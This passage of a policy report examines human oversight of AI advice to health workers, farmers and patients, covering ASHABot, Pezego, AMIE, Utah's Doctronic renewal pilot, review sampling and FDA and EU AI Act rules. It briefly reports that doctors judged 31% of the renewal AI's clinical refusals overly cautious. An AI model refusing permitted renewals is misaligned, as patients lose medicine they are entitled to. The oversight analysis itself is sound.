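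Following the peer may not always have been a mistake. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that experienced colleagues are often a better guide than the manual to what a family will accept. An ASHA who copies a colleague's compromise with a hostile family may therefore be acting sensibly. This defence applies to the harder cases, but not to a wrong vaccination date. Radhika was also invented, and a chatbot that imitates a colleague's manner doesn't have to face the people who followed its bad advice, as a real colleague would.

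### What people like and what protects them

In the table, the versions' ranking by preference is almost the reverse of their ranking by how often the ASHAs noticed errors. A developer choosing by popularity would have picked the version whose wrong advice the ASHAs accepted nine times out of ten.

Using the official voice for everything might make the ASHAs better at judging answers, but it may also stop them from asking some questions. They had good reasons for disliking that voice. Several said that the friendly chatbot would let them ask about things like vaginal discharge or family planning without feeling judged. One had typed 1,000 vaccine vials into a form instead of 100, and she stopped asking about her mistakes after her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. She may not ask a chatbot about them either if it sounds like her supervisor.

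Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the chatbot change its voice during the conversation. It would be friendly while an ASHA explores a subject, then become official and cite the guideline when she is about to act, for example by giving a dose or referring a patient. They also suggest combining the voices by pairing a colleague's story with the official rule. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. It used single screenshots, and the official voice may lose its effect once people have heard it every day for a month.

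Whatever voice they choose, developers need to measure whether users can reject wrong answers. Asking users if they are satisfied won't reveal this. In the ASHABot study, 95.7% of the ASHAs' replies to a short poll rated the answer as helpful, but we can learn very little from those ratings about the 40 or so answers that may have been wrong.

### An officer who reviews each draft

The Ghanaian service, Pezego, is closer to the cataract system that Ramjee and colleagues decided not to copy. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A farmer photographs a pest and sends a report through a phone app. The AI drafts advice using a database of registered pesticides, and another AI step checks the draft against the rules on approved chemicals, doses and stages of crop growth. A government extension officer, whose job is to advise farmers, approves or edits the draft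 before the farmer receives it.

This design can catch confident mistakes because the officer doesn't have to wait for the AI to signal that it is stuck. These mistakes matter because two thirds of the 36 farmers surveyed had previously dealt with pests by buying chemicals from a shop without advice.

Officers reviewed 135 drafts and made substantive changes to 19 (14.1%). In 16 of these, they changed the advice on pesticides or doses. Many of these edits added useful details, such as the local brand name or how much to put in a knapsack sprayer. Without those details, a farmer might have struggled to follow the draft, even if nothing in it was false.

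It's hard to tell from these figures how well the officers catch errors. They accepted 116 drafts, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the officers didn't read them closely. Li and colleagues treat the officers' decisions as the correct answers, so when an AI judge flagged two drafts that the officers had accepted, the researchers counted both flags as false alarms. One or both drafts could have contained errors that the officers missed. A better test would slip in some drafts with known mistakes and count how many the officers catch.

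All 135 drafts also came from training sessions, where officers presumably had time to read and no farmers waiting. In their normal work, the officers surveyed support an average of 1,481 farmers each, though a few very large caseloads raise this average. If each of those farmers sent one report during the five-month main season, an officer would have about ten to read each day, on top of their other work. ASHABot's nurses ignored most requests. Pezego's officers have a stronger reason to respond because advising farmers is their job, but a tired officer can also clear the queue by approving every draft.

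Automatic checks can reduce the number of bad drafts that officers have to catch. In a simulation with 1,240 invented cases, scored by an AI judge, a language model on its own followed all the safety rules in 62% of cases, compared with 94% for the full system. The full system would still break at least one rule in about 74 cases.

Pezego also saves time by reusing advice that an officer has approved before. In the simulation, it answered 59.6% of cases this way. The crop, pest and growth stage have to match, and the location and the description of the damage have to be similar enough. Li and colleagues write that officers validate all drafts, but also that the system serves reused advice immediately, so it's unclear whether an officer looks at it again. If not, one officer's approval covers many farms, and any mistake in the approved advice reaches every later farmer with the same problem.

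About 94% of the farmers agreed that they trusted the advice more when they knew an officer had checked it. But they depend on the officer's care, and can't see whether the officer studied the draft or approved it in two seconds.

### People who read little or only listen

The farmers who tried Pezego also asked for voice messages and for Twi, a widely spoken Ghanaian language. Voice services could reach people who can't use a written chatbot. But the studies of the most similar users are small or measure something else, and none of those discussed below measures how often people who can't read accept wrong advice.

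The most direct study, *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems for new users* (2021), had only five participants, all with low text literacy and little or no experience of technology. They asked a voice assistant about crops, and all of them needed two or three attempts to complete a request. When the assistant misunderstood them, they always gave it a low rating for trust. They could notice this kind of failure because anyone can tell when a question about tomatoes gets an answer about something else, but a wrong pesticide dose gives no such clue.

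*Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a WhatsApp service in Pakistan that combines soil sensor readings with a language model. It can reply with voice notes in local languages, so farm workers who cannot read well can use it. The five participants had soon lost interest in an ordinary dashboard, but they used the WhatsApp service almost daily. The system answered more than 90% of 99 test questions correctly, but the researchers wrote the questions with AI and had other AI models mark the answers. The pilot shows that people will use such a service, but it does not show that they can tell when the advice is wrong.

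Much larger services have published even less about errors. Ask Viamo Anything, in Zambia, lets people ask an AI questions over an ordinary phone call, without a smartphone or the internet. It has had 40,000 callers and over a million questions, according to ICTworks, a website about technology in international development. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025) reports that people in the pilot called the company's phone service an average of 5 times before the AI was added and 25 times after. The pilot included only English speakers who already used the service often. Only about 2% of Zambians speak English as their first language, so the pilot probably left out the people with the least schooling.

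Speech recognition adds errors of its own. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) describes the development of a service for Telugu-speaking farmers in India. Freely available speech recognition models had error rates of 50% or more with dialects, slang and farm noise, and the system sometimes gave wrong dosages. The developers have since restricted the system's sources and collected recordings of real farm conversations. Ramadugo runs the company behind the service, so the paper's account of early failures is more believable than its claim that the system now works well.

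ASHABot had similar trouble. It once transcribed a question about a baby's slow breathing as one about a "slow mother-in-law", because the Hindi words sound alike. GPT-4's reply pointed out the likely transcription error. When the chatbot couldn't answer a spoken question, it displayed the transcription so that the ASHA could correct it. Some ASHAs became more careful after seeing these mistakes, and one stopped using voice for questions about vaccines.

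That safeguard works only if the user can read the transcript. Someone on a basic phone can't see it, scroll back to check a dose or compare two answers. The system would have to repeat the question aloud and wait for the caller to confirm it before answering. This would catch many misheard words, but not wrong answers to questions the system heard correctly.

A trial in Nigeria will test a voice hotline that gives rural health workers access to AI, according to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*. Health workers are not the people with the least schooling, but those people could hear the AI's audio through them. When Sehgal and colleagues showed 20 ASHAs a chatbot meant only for practising difficult conversations, several wanted to play its audio to families or ask it clinical questions. A family would then hear a confident voice, recommended by a health worker they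 know, from a system not designed to advise them.

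## Clinicians who check what an AI tells patients

Pezego's officers and ASHABot's nurses had to fit their checking around other work. At a primary care clinic in Boston, a doctor watched each patient's whole conversation with an AI, ready to interrupt. Few services could do this, because it takes a doctor's time for every patient. Utah is trying a less time-consuming approach with AI prescription renewals. Doctors approve every renewal at first, but the plan is for them to check only a sample later, after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy.

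### A doctor watching each conversation

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google diagnostic system. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a Boston clinic used it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms by text, then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor.

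Seven internists shared the supervision. One of them followed each conversation on a video call through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. The supervisors had instructions to interrupt in four situations:

- Someone was at immediate risk of harm, including self-harm.
- The conversation with the AI was causing the patient serious distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
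- The patient asked to stop.

Supervisors also spoke to the patient as soon as the conversation ended, to answer questions and correct any errors they had noticed.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, and they made a remark to the patient in only three cases. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and there was none. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described the patient's past operation as upcoming.

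This is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare dangers. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The number of interventions also doesn't include errors the supervisors overlooked. And these patients were safer than the general public. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems. Just over half of the patients said they were extremely confident about filling in medical forms by themselves.

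Each patient then saw a different clinician, who received the transcript and an automatic summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, but the researchers kept this from patients and clinicians. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. The true share may be higher, since clinicians too busy to read a transcript may also have been too busy to fill in a survey.

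The appointment protected patients even when the clinician hadn't read anything, because the clinician still assessed the problem. Without it, a patient might have gone home believing AMIE's top suggestion, which was the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in only 56% of cases. AMIE's first seven suggestions included such a match in 90% of cases.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. State law normally reserves the decision to renew for licensed professionals, but Utah can relax its rules for companies that want to test AI. The official terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement lasts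 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more.

The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. The drugs include contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks these details against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

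The agreement reduces the amount of checking in stages:

| Patients | Decisions that doctors review | When they review them |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | All | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Next 1,000 | All | Afterwards |
| Everyone later | 5–10% each month | Afterwards |

Doctronic has to measure how often doctors agree with its AI, but its pilot agreement sets no minimum rate for moving to the next stage. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a sister pilot run by a company called Legion does require minimum rates of more than 98% on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

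### The first results

Doctronic might have failed Legion's test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the AI's recommendations.

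The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Any errors the first doctor missed would be among the approved renewals, which got no second opinion. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

Utah state officials told the medical board in a presentation, *Healthcare AI*, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, but two doctors who read the same incomplete information can agree and both be wrong.

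When the AI declined to renew a prescription for clinical reasons, doctors considered the decision overly cautious 31% of the time. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who need their medicine, but the early reviews would not cover the changed system, so doctors would have to review its decisions to find out whether it approves too much.

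About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The disagreements Doctronic had analysed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The state had no strong evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most of them later.

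Doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026, but the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It is unclear how closely doctors will check the next stage, because Fierce Healthcare says they will review a 10% sample, while the agreement requires a review of all decisions for 1,000 patients.

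### What the doctors could not see

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which had begun without its knowledge. It argued that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was reviewing every refill.

That reply doesn't fully answer the board. A reviewing doctor can judge only the information the AI has collected, and a pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has received, not their recent blood tests or diagnoses. A patient may have developed kidney disease without knowing that it affects the safety of their tablets. If the AI doesn't learn of the disease, the renewal will look as reasonable to the doctor as it did to the AI.

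The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But the office decided not to require access to patients' full medical records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of the people the service is meant to help. The office instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free remote appointment, and note the reason if they refuse both.

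The office defends this choice partly by saying that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, it proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory results before releasing some renewals of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test on file for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The list apparently did not exclude every medicine that needs such monitoring. The office also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and having the AI ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. The state's later presentation to the board lists one drug removed and stricter requirements on medical records.

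Utah has extended the idea to new prescriptions. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reported in October that Nolla Health's AI may prescribe acne treatment, again with three stages of review by doctors. Reviewers have more to check here because no doctor has already decided that the patient should take the drug.

### Who is liable for a wrong renewal

Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for problems it causes. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not yet settled whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility.

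Insurance helps a patient only if the patient has a claim against the company, and Doctronic tried to prevent such claims through its terms of service. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the limit for renewals. The State of Utah's presentation lists changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot.

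The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but in it the state's licensing authority promises not to act against a doctor solely for being the "named prescriber" on the AI's renewals. This protection covers only doctors who don't interact directly with the patient or another health care provider, so a doctor who phones a patient to ask about their kidneys would seem to lose it. That gives a cautious doctor a reason not to call, though the limit has some logic, since a doctor who talks to the patient is practising medicine in the ordinary way.

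### What each arrangement can catch

A live supervisor can notice a question the AI has failed to ask and put it to the patient, as one of the Boston doctors did. Supervisors can also see that a patient is upset or has misunderstood something. But they have to recognise the problem quickly, and each can safely watch only one conversation at a time. They also can't see what the patient does the next day.

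A clinician who reviews each answer before release can stop a wrong one from reaching the patient, if they recognise the error. This approach suits decisions that can wait, such as renewing a prescription for someone who still has a week's tablets. It works badly for a person with chest pain, who needs an answer immediately. The reviewer sees a finished case and can easily miss something that the AI never asked about, although a good reviewer will sometimes send the case back for more information.

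Reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards works best for finding patterns. If an AI often forgets to ask patients on blood thinners about aspirin, a reviewer will probably notice within a few dozen transcripts, and the developer can correct the problem for everyone. Sampling does little for a patient whose transcript nobody reads. Even when a reviewer finds an error, the patient has already received the advice. If the AI wrongly renewed a prescription for 90 days, there may still be time to phone the patient, but someone told to stay at home with a heart attack may already have died.

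None of the three is good at finding rare errors early. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong and each patient requests one renewal. There is a 78% chance that the renewals for Utah's first 250 patients include no such error, and a 29% chance that those for the first 1,250 include none. Doctors could review every case perfectly and still move to the 5–10% sample without having seen a serious error.

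### The cost of reviewing everything

An example with invented numbers shows how much time reviewing takes. A service gives 10,000 answers a week, and 100 of them (1%) are harmful. Reviewers spend two minutes on each answer and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they see. They could read every answer, a random 5%, or the 10% that software rates riskiest, which in this example include half of the harmful ones.

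| Answers reviewed | Number | Harmful answers seen | Harmful answers caught | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 333 hours |
| Random 5% | 500 | 5 | 4 | 17 hours |
| Riskiest 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 33 hours |

Reading every answer takes more than eight full-time reviewers, who still miss 20 of the 100 harmful ones. Reading the random sample takes less than half of one reviewer's week but misses 96. If reviewers read the sample after the answers are released, the four harmful answers they find have already reached patients.

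The random sample can still show how often the AI gives harmful answers. If reviewers find four in 500, that is 0.8%, and correcting for the 20% they miss gives the true rate of 1%. One week's figure is unreliable, since they might easily find one harmful answer or seven. Over 13 weeks they would read 6,500 answers and find about 52 harmful ones, and their estimate would usually fall between 0.7% and 1.3%. That is precise enough for them to notice if an update to the AI doubles the error rate.

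This calculation works only if the service knows how many errors its reviewers miss. If they actually recognised 40% of harmful answers, finding the same four would mean an error rate of 2%. The service can measure how many they miss by planting known errors, as Pezego could do with its drafts.

Reviewing the riskiest answers catches ten times as many harmful ones as reviewing the random sample, and takes twice as long. But it depends on software that can recognise risk, and confident mistakes like ASHABot's may not look risky. Reviewers also can't estimate the overall error rate from the riskiest answers, because those answers are not typical. A sensible service would therefore review both the riskiest answers and a random sample, which would take about 50 hours a week. Utah's design is similar, since the AI passes difficult cases to doctors and some of the rest are randomly sampled for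 review.

### Blame without control

Requiring a human to approve the AI's decisions may only provide someone to blame. A doctor with a long queue learns that the AI is nearly always right and starts approving its decisions by habit. When a patient is harmed, the doctor's name is on the prescription, though the doctor had no realistic chance of finding the error. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

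A good deal of indirect evidence supports this objection. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that doctors in ordinary primary care often approve renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests or changes in health, though it admits that precise national data are limited. More than a quarter of the Boston clinicians who returned surveys had not read the AI's transcript or summary. The physicians who answered questions about skin disease sometimes gave up a correct answer when the AI disagreed, even though they had no queue of patients waiting.

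Doctronic's plans could increase the pressure. According to the ABC News story, Oskowitz imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today. The state also expects some doctors to put their names on renewals without any contact with the patient, as the clause about named prescribers shows.

None of this measures how many harmful answers a hurried reviewer misses. The Utah results are some evidence against the objection, because doctors who approved by habit would not have questioned 9% of the AI's recommendations. But the Utah doctors were reviewing a closely watched pilot for their own employer while few patients were using it. Their attention may fade after they have approved several thousand renewals and found hardly anything wrong.

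The Utah office's comparison with ordinary care suggests another reply. If doctors already approve renewals with little thought, an AI that asks every patient about side effects may be an improvement, even if the doctor who reviews its work adds nothing. This is a reasonable argument for using the AI, but it doesn't justify counting the doctor's approval as a separate safeguard. On this argument, safety depends on the AI's questions and the choice of drugs, so regulators should test those directly.

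It would be better to give reviewers real control. The Boston supervisors had one conversation to watch, clear reasons to interrupt and the power to do so. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that overseers need enough time, clear responsibilities and the ability to step in. Utah could add protection for doctors who contact patients, so that those with doubts have no legal reason to keep quiet.

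Liability can also shift to whoever controls the workload. A company that decides how many cases each doctor reviews should pay for errors when the pace makes them likely. Doctors should still keep some liability, because someone who risks nothing has less reason to read carefully. A fair rule might hold doctors responsible for errors that a careful reader would have found in the time available, and the company responsible for the rest.

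Time remains the hardest thing to provide. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in June one member, Stephen Voss, asked how to give clinicians an incentive to spend time evaluating AI. Spending less time on each answer so that reviewers can read more of them is unlikely to help. Suppose the reviewers in the invented example cut their reading time to 30 seconds per answer and then recognise only 20% of harmful answers. Reading all 10,000 answers would take 83 hours and catch 20 harmful ones, while carefully reading the riskiest tenth takes 33 hours and catches 40. The hurried reviewers would also approve the other 80 harmful answers, and patients would have reason to think that a doctor had checked them.

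## US and EU rules on who must be able to check

Doctors checked the AI in the Boston and Utah services because a research plan and an agreement with the state required it. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have no such arrangement, so their protection depends on the general law. In the United States, makers of software that gives medical recommendations can avoid device regulation if the software is for health professionals who can examine the reasons behind its advice. In the EU, the AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) to design it so that people can oversee it, and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to assign competent people to do so. Both laws rely on a capable person being available, but a patient using a general chatbot at home usually has nobody like that, and neither law provides one.

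### The American exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software whose maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Before selling a moderate-risk device, the maker usually has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document on the exemption, sets out four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

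1. It does not process medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors. A program that looks for a tumour in a scan fails this condition, but one that works from the radiologist's written report can pass.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
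4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

To meet the independent-review condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, and point out any missing information about the patient. The agency doesn't think software for urgent decisions can qualify, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the reasons and is more prone to automation bias.

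In effect, Congress made the doctor the overseer in place of the FDA. But the condition is about whether the software enables a doctor to review its reasons, and the doctor may not review them well. The physicians who answered questions about skin disease could see the AI tool's sources and still missed most of its errors.

Software that advises patients can't qualify for the exemption, because two of the conditions require the user to be a health professional. One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads the history of a patient with chronic back pain and recommends either conservative treatment or a referral to a surgeon. The agency does not intend to regulate this program if a professional reviews the recommendation. The policy would not cover the same program if its maker offered it directly to patients. The distinction makes sense, because a patient could read the same guidelines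 but often couldn't tell whether the program had applied them correctly.

### Why a general chatbot is not automatically a device

A regulator has to establish that a product is for a medical purpose before the exemption matters. Software can fall outside the exemption without being a device. A calendar app, for example, doesn't meet the four conditions, but it isn't a device because it isn't intended for diagnosing disease.

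The FDA's guidance states that software functions that support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". The statement appears in a discussion of advice about prevention, diagnosis and treatment, so the maker of a dedicated symptom checker would struggle to argue that the statement doesn't apply. But a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can more easily deny that it intends a medical use. The guidance is also non-binding, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements against some low-risk software that counts as a device.

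ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is a harder case. Users can upload their health records and get help understanding test results and preparing for appointments. OpenAI states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), written by two students, argues that this disclaimer isn't enough. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from other evidence, such as its design and what the company knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms, and the article argues that if the company does nothing to stop them, diagnosis is one of the intended uses.

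This argument is fairly strong for a product that invites people to upload their medical records, but weaker for a general chatbot. If knowing about medical use were enough to make a product a medical device, search engines would be medical devices too, since their owners know that people search for symptoms.

The FDA has so far not treated general chatbots as medical devices. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots were outside the agency's purview. A government spokesperson told the publication that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. A product called UpDoc may be a partial exception. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025, and it uses a language model to handle the conversation on top of a fixed protocol.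 Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared.

Whether the FDA reviews a product therefore depends heavily on how the company describes it. Many health trackers and similar products stay outside FDA review as long as their makers avoid explicit medical claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026). Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reports that many developers present chatbots as wellness or companionship tools to avoid device rules, but people use them for their mental health anyway.

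This gives developers a bad incentive. A company that tests its chatbot on diagnosis and advertises the results takes on years of regulatory work, while a competitor that adds a disclaimer may avoid it. The patient can't judge the advice in either case and might reasonably prefer the company that tested its chatbot.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer the doctor several options, even when only one was medically sensible. The main change is that the FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements on software that recommends a single option in such cases, if the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide when only one option is appropriate.

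The FDA also loosened its policy on risk scores. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and test results does not have to meet device requirements. The FDA still regulates programs that predict a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, because the doctor would have to act quickly.

In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, Cooley criticises the agency for citing only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. That is weak support for a rule about doctors, but the experiment on skin disease showed that the concern is sound.

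None of these changes helps patients. Covington found no new policy on symptom checkers, health chatbots or other consumer tools. Earlier drafts had proposed leaving some consumer tools alone, but the FDA dropped this proposal from its 2022 guidance and did not restore it in 2026. The agency planned to revise a separate policy on mobile medical apps, and the revision might clarify which symptom checkers it will regulate. Until it does, developers know that software that advises patients can count as a device, but not whether the FDA will regulate it.

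### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA returned to the subject on 18 August 2026 with a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. On its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that it is not proposing a policy change and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. But the paper treats the user's ability to evaluate advice as a safety issue.

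It rates the risk of a function in two ways. One is how independently the software acts, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) divides into four levels:

- It gives information without directing anyone, as with a risk score.
- It directs the user towards an action, for example by strongly recommending emergency care.
- It acts under a health professional's supervision.
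- It acts entirely on its own, for instance by prescribing a drug.

The other is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash carries little risk, while advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries a lot, even though both are only information.

The FDA is considering whether to rate advice to patients as riskier than the same advice to professionals, because patients may be less able to judge its reliability. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency connects this idea with the independent-review condition of the exemption. If the FDA adopts this idea, a user's lack of expertise could increase the amount of evidence a developer has to provide, in addition to ruling out an exemption.

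The FDA also recognises that a chatbot's advice may still be an instruction even if it includes a line such as "talk to your doctor", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A conversation can also begin with general information and gradually turn into directions, so the agency is considering tests of whole conversations. It would count both missed emergencies and needless trips to hospital as failures.

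Innolitics lists ten abilities that developers might have to test, including asking follow-up questions, avoiding excessive reassurance, and communicating with people who have low health literacy. All of these would have been useful to participants in the Oxford trial. After these tests, a developer would confirm that the product works in realistic conditions, using one of five methods that range from running it on old patient records to a full clinical study.

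Most of these methods would miss how real patients use the software. One of them, "shadow deployment", runs the software during real care without anyone seeing or acting on its output. That can show whether its answers are right, but not what patients do with them, which was a large part of the problem in the Oxford trial. Another method uses trained actors as patients, but an actor who has learned a case may mention symptoms that a real patient would leave out. A product for the public needs a test in which untrained people use it and then decide what to do. The FDA's list includes studies that could do this, but the agency doesn't expect to require one for every product.

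The paper also considers accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For example, independent clinicians might review a sample of real conversations. But early users would bear the extra risk, and they couldn't tell from the answers that the evidence was still incomplete.

None of this matters for a product that the FDA doesn't consider a device, and the paper doesn't say which products those are. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a critical threshold issue for developers and warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. It received hundreds of comments on the new paper by the autumn, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate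 generative AI in medtech?*

### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

European law starts from the system's risk rather than from an exemption for expert users. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. The provider builds some safeguards into the system and specifies others for the deployer to put in place.

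Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These requirements cover much of what Ditz and colleagues say an overseer needs, since competence gives epistemic access and authority gives causal power. Deployers must also monitor the system and report serious incidents.

A system can count as high-risk in two ways:

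- It is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, or is such a product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Medical devices are the main example for patients. Software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment decisions usually needs this assessment.
- Its purpose is on a list in Annex III of the Act. The list covers areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and access to public services, and it includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. A listed system can still escape if it has no material influence on decisions.

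Intended purpose matters a great deal in the EU, as it does in the United States. A general chatbot is not a medical device just because patients ask it about their symptoms. Most other advice to lay users isn't high-risk either. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a judge research the law, but not AI that helps a tenant prepare for a hearing. It also leaves out advice on what to charge for milk or which pesticide to buy. People who receive this advice may be just as unable to spot a mistake, but the oversight articles don't apply to it.

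### The same chatbot at home and in a hospital

Article 3 defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". Someone who asks a chatbot about their own headache is therefore not a deployer. The definition spares patients legal duties they could not carry out, but leaves nobody with those duties.

The following examples assume that the high-risk rules already apply:

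| Situation | Deployer | Who has to assign an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| A patient at home asks a general chatbot about symptoms | Nobody | Nobody |
| A patient at home uses a symptom checker sold as a medical device | Nobody | Nobody, though the provider must design it for oversight |
| A hospital offers the general chatbot to answer questions about visiting hours | The hospital | Nobody, because this use is not high-risk |
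| A hospital sets up the general chatbot to sort emergency patients | The hospital | The hospital |

In the last case, the hospital also takes on the provider's duties, because under Article 25 anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The hospital would have to meet the design requirements for a model it did not build and find staff to oversee it. Some hospitals will sensibly buy a certified product instead. Others may offer nothing, and their patients will ask the same chatbot at home, where the Act requires no overseer.

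The gap is clearest with the symptom checker. Its provider must make oversight possible, but the only person present is the patient. They can stop the conversation or ignore the answer, as Article 14 provides, but they don't know when they should. Medical device law still gives the patient some protection, because the maker must collect clinical evidence and follow up on problems after sale, but this protection doesn't come from anyone overseeing the conversation.

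A company can be both the provider and the deployer of an AI system. Arguably, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is both, because it is using the chatbot under its own authority. If courts accepted this argument, the company would have to assign competent overseers to its high-risk services, though not to a general chatbot.

The exclusion covers only personal use, so a shop owner who asks for business advice is a deployer. If business advice were high-risk, the owner would have to assign oversight to someone competent. In a one-person shop that could only be the owner, so having a deployer would not help much if the owner couldn't check the advice.

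### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

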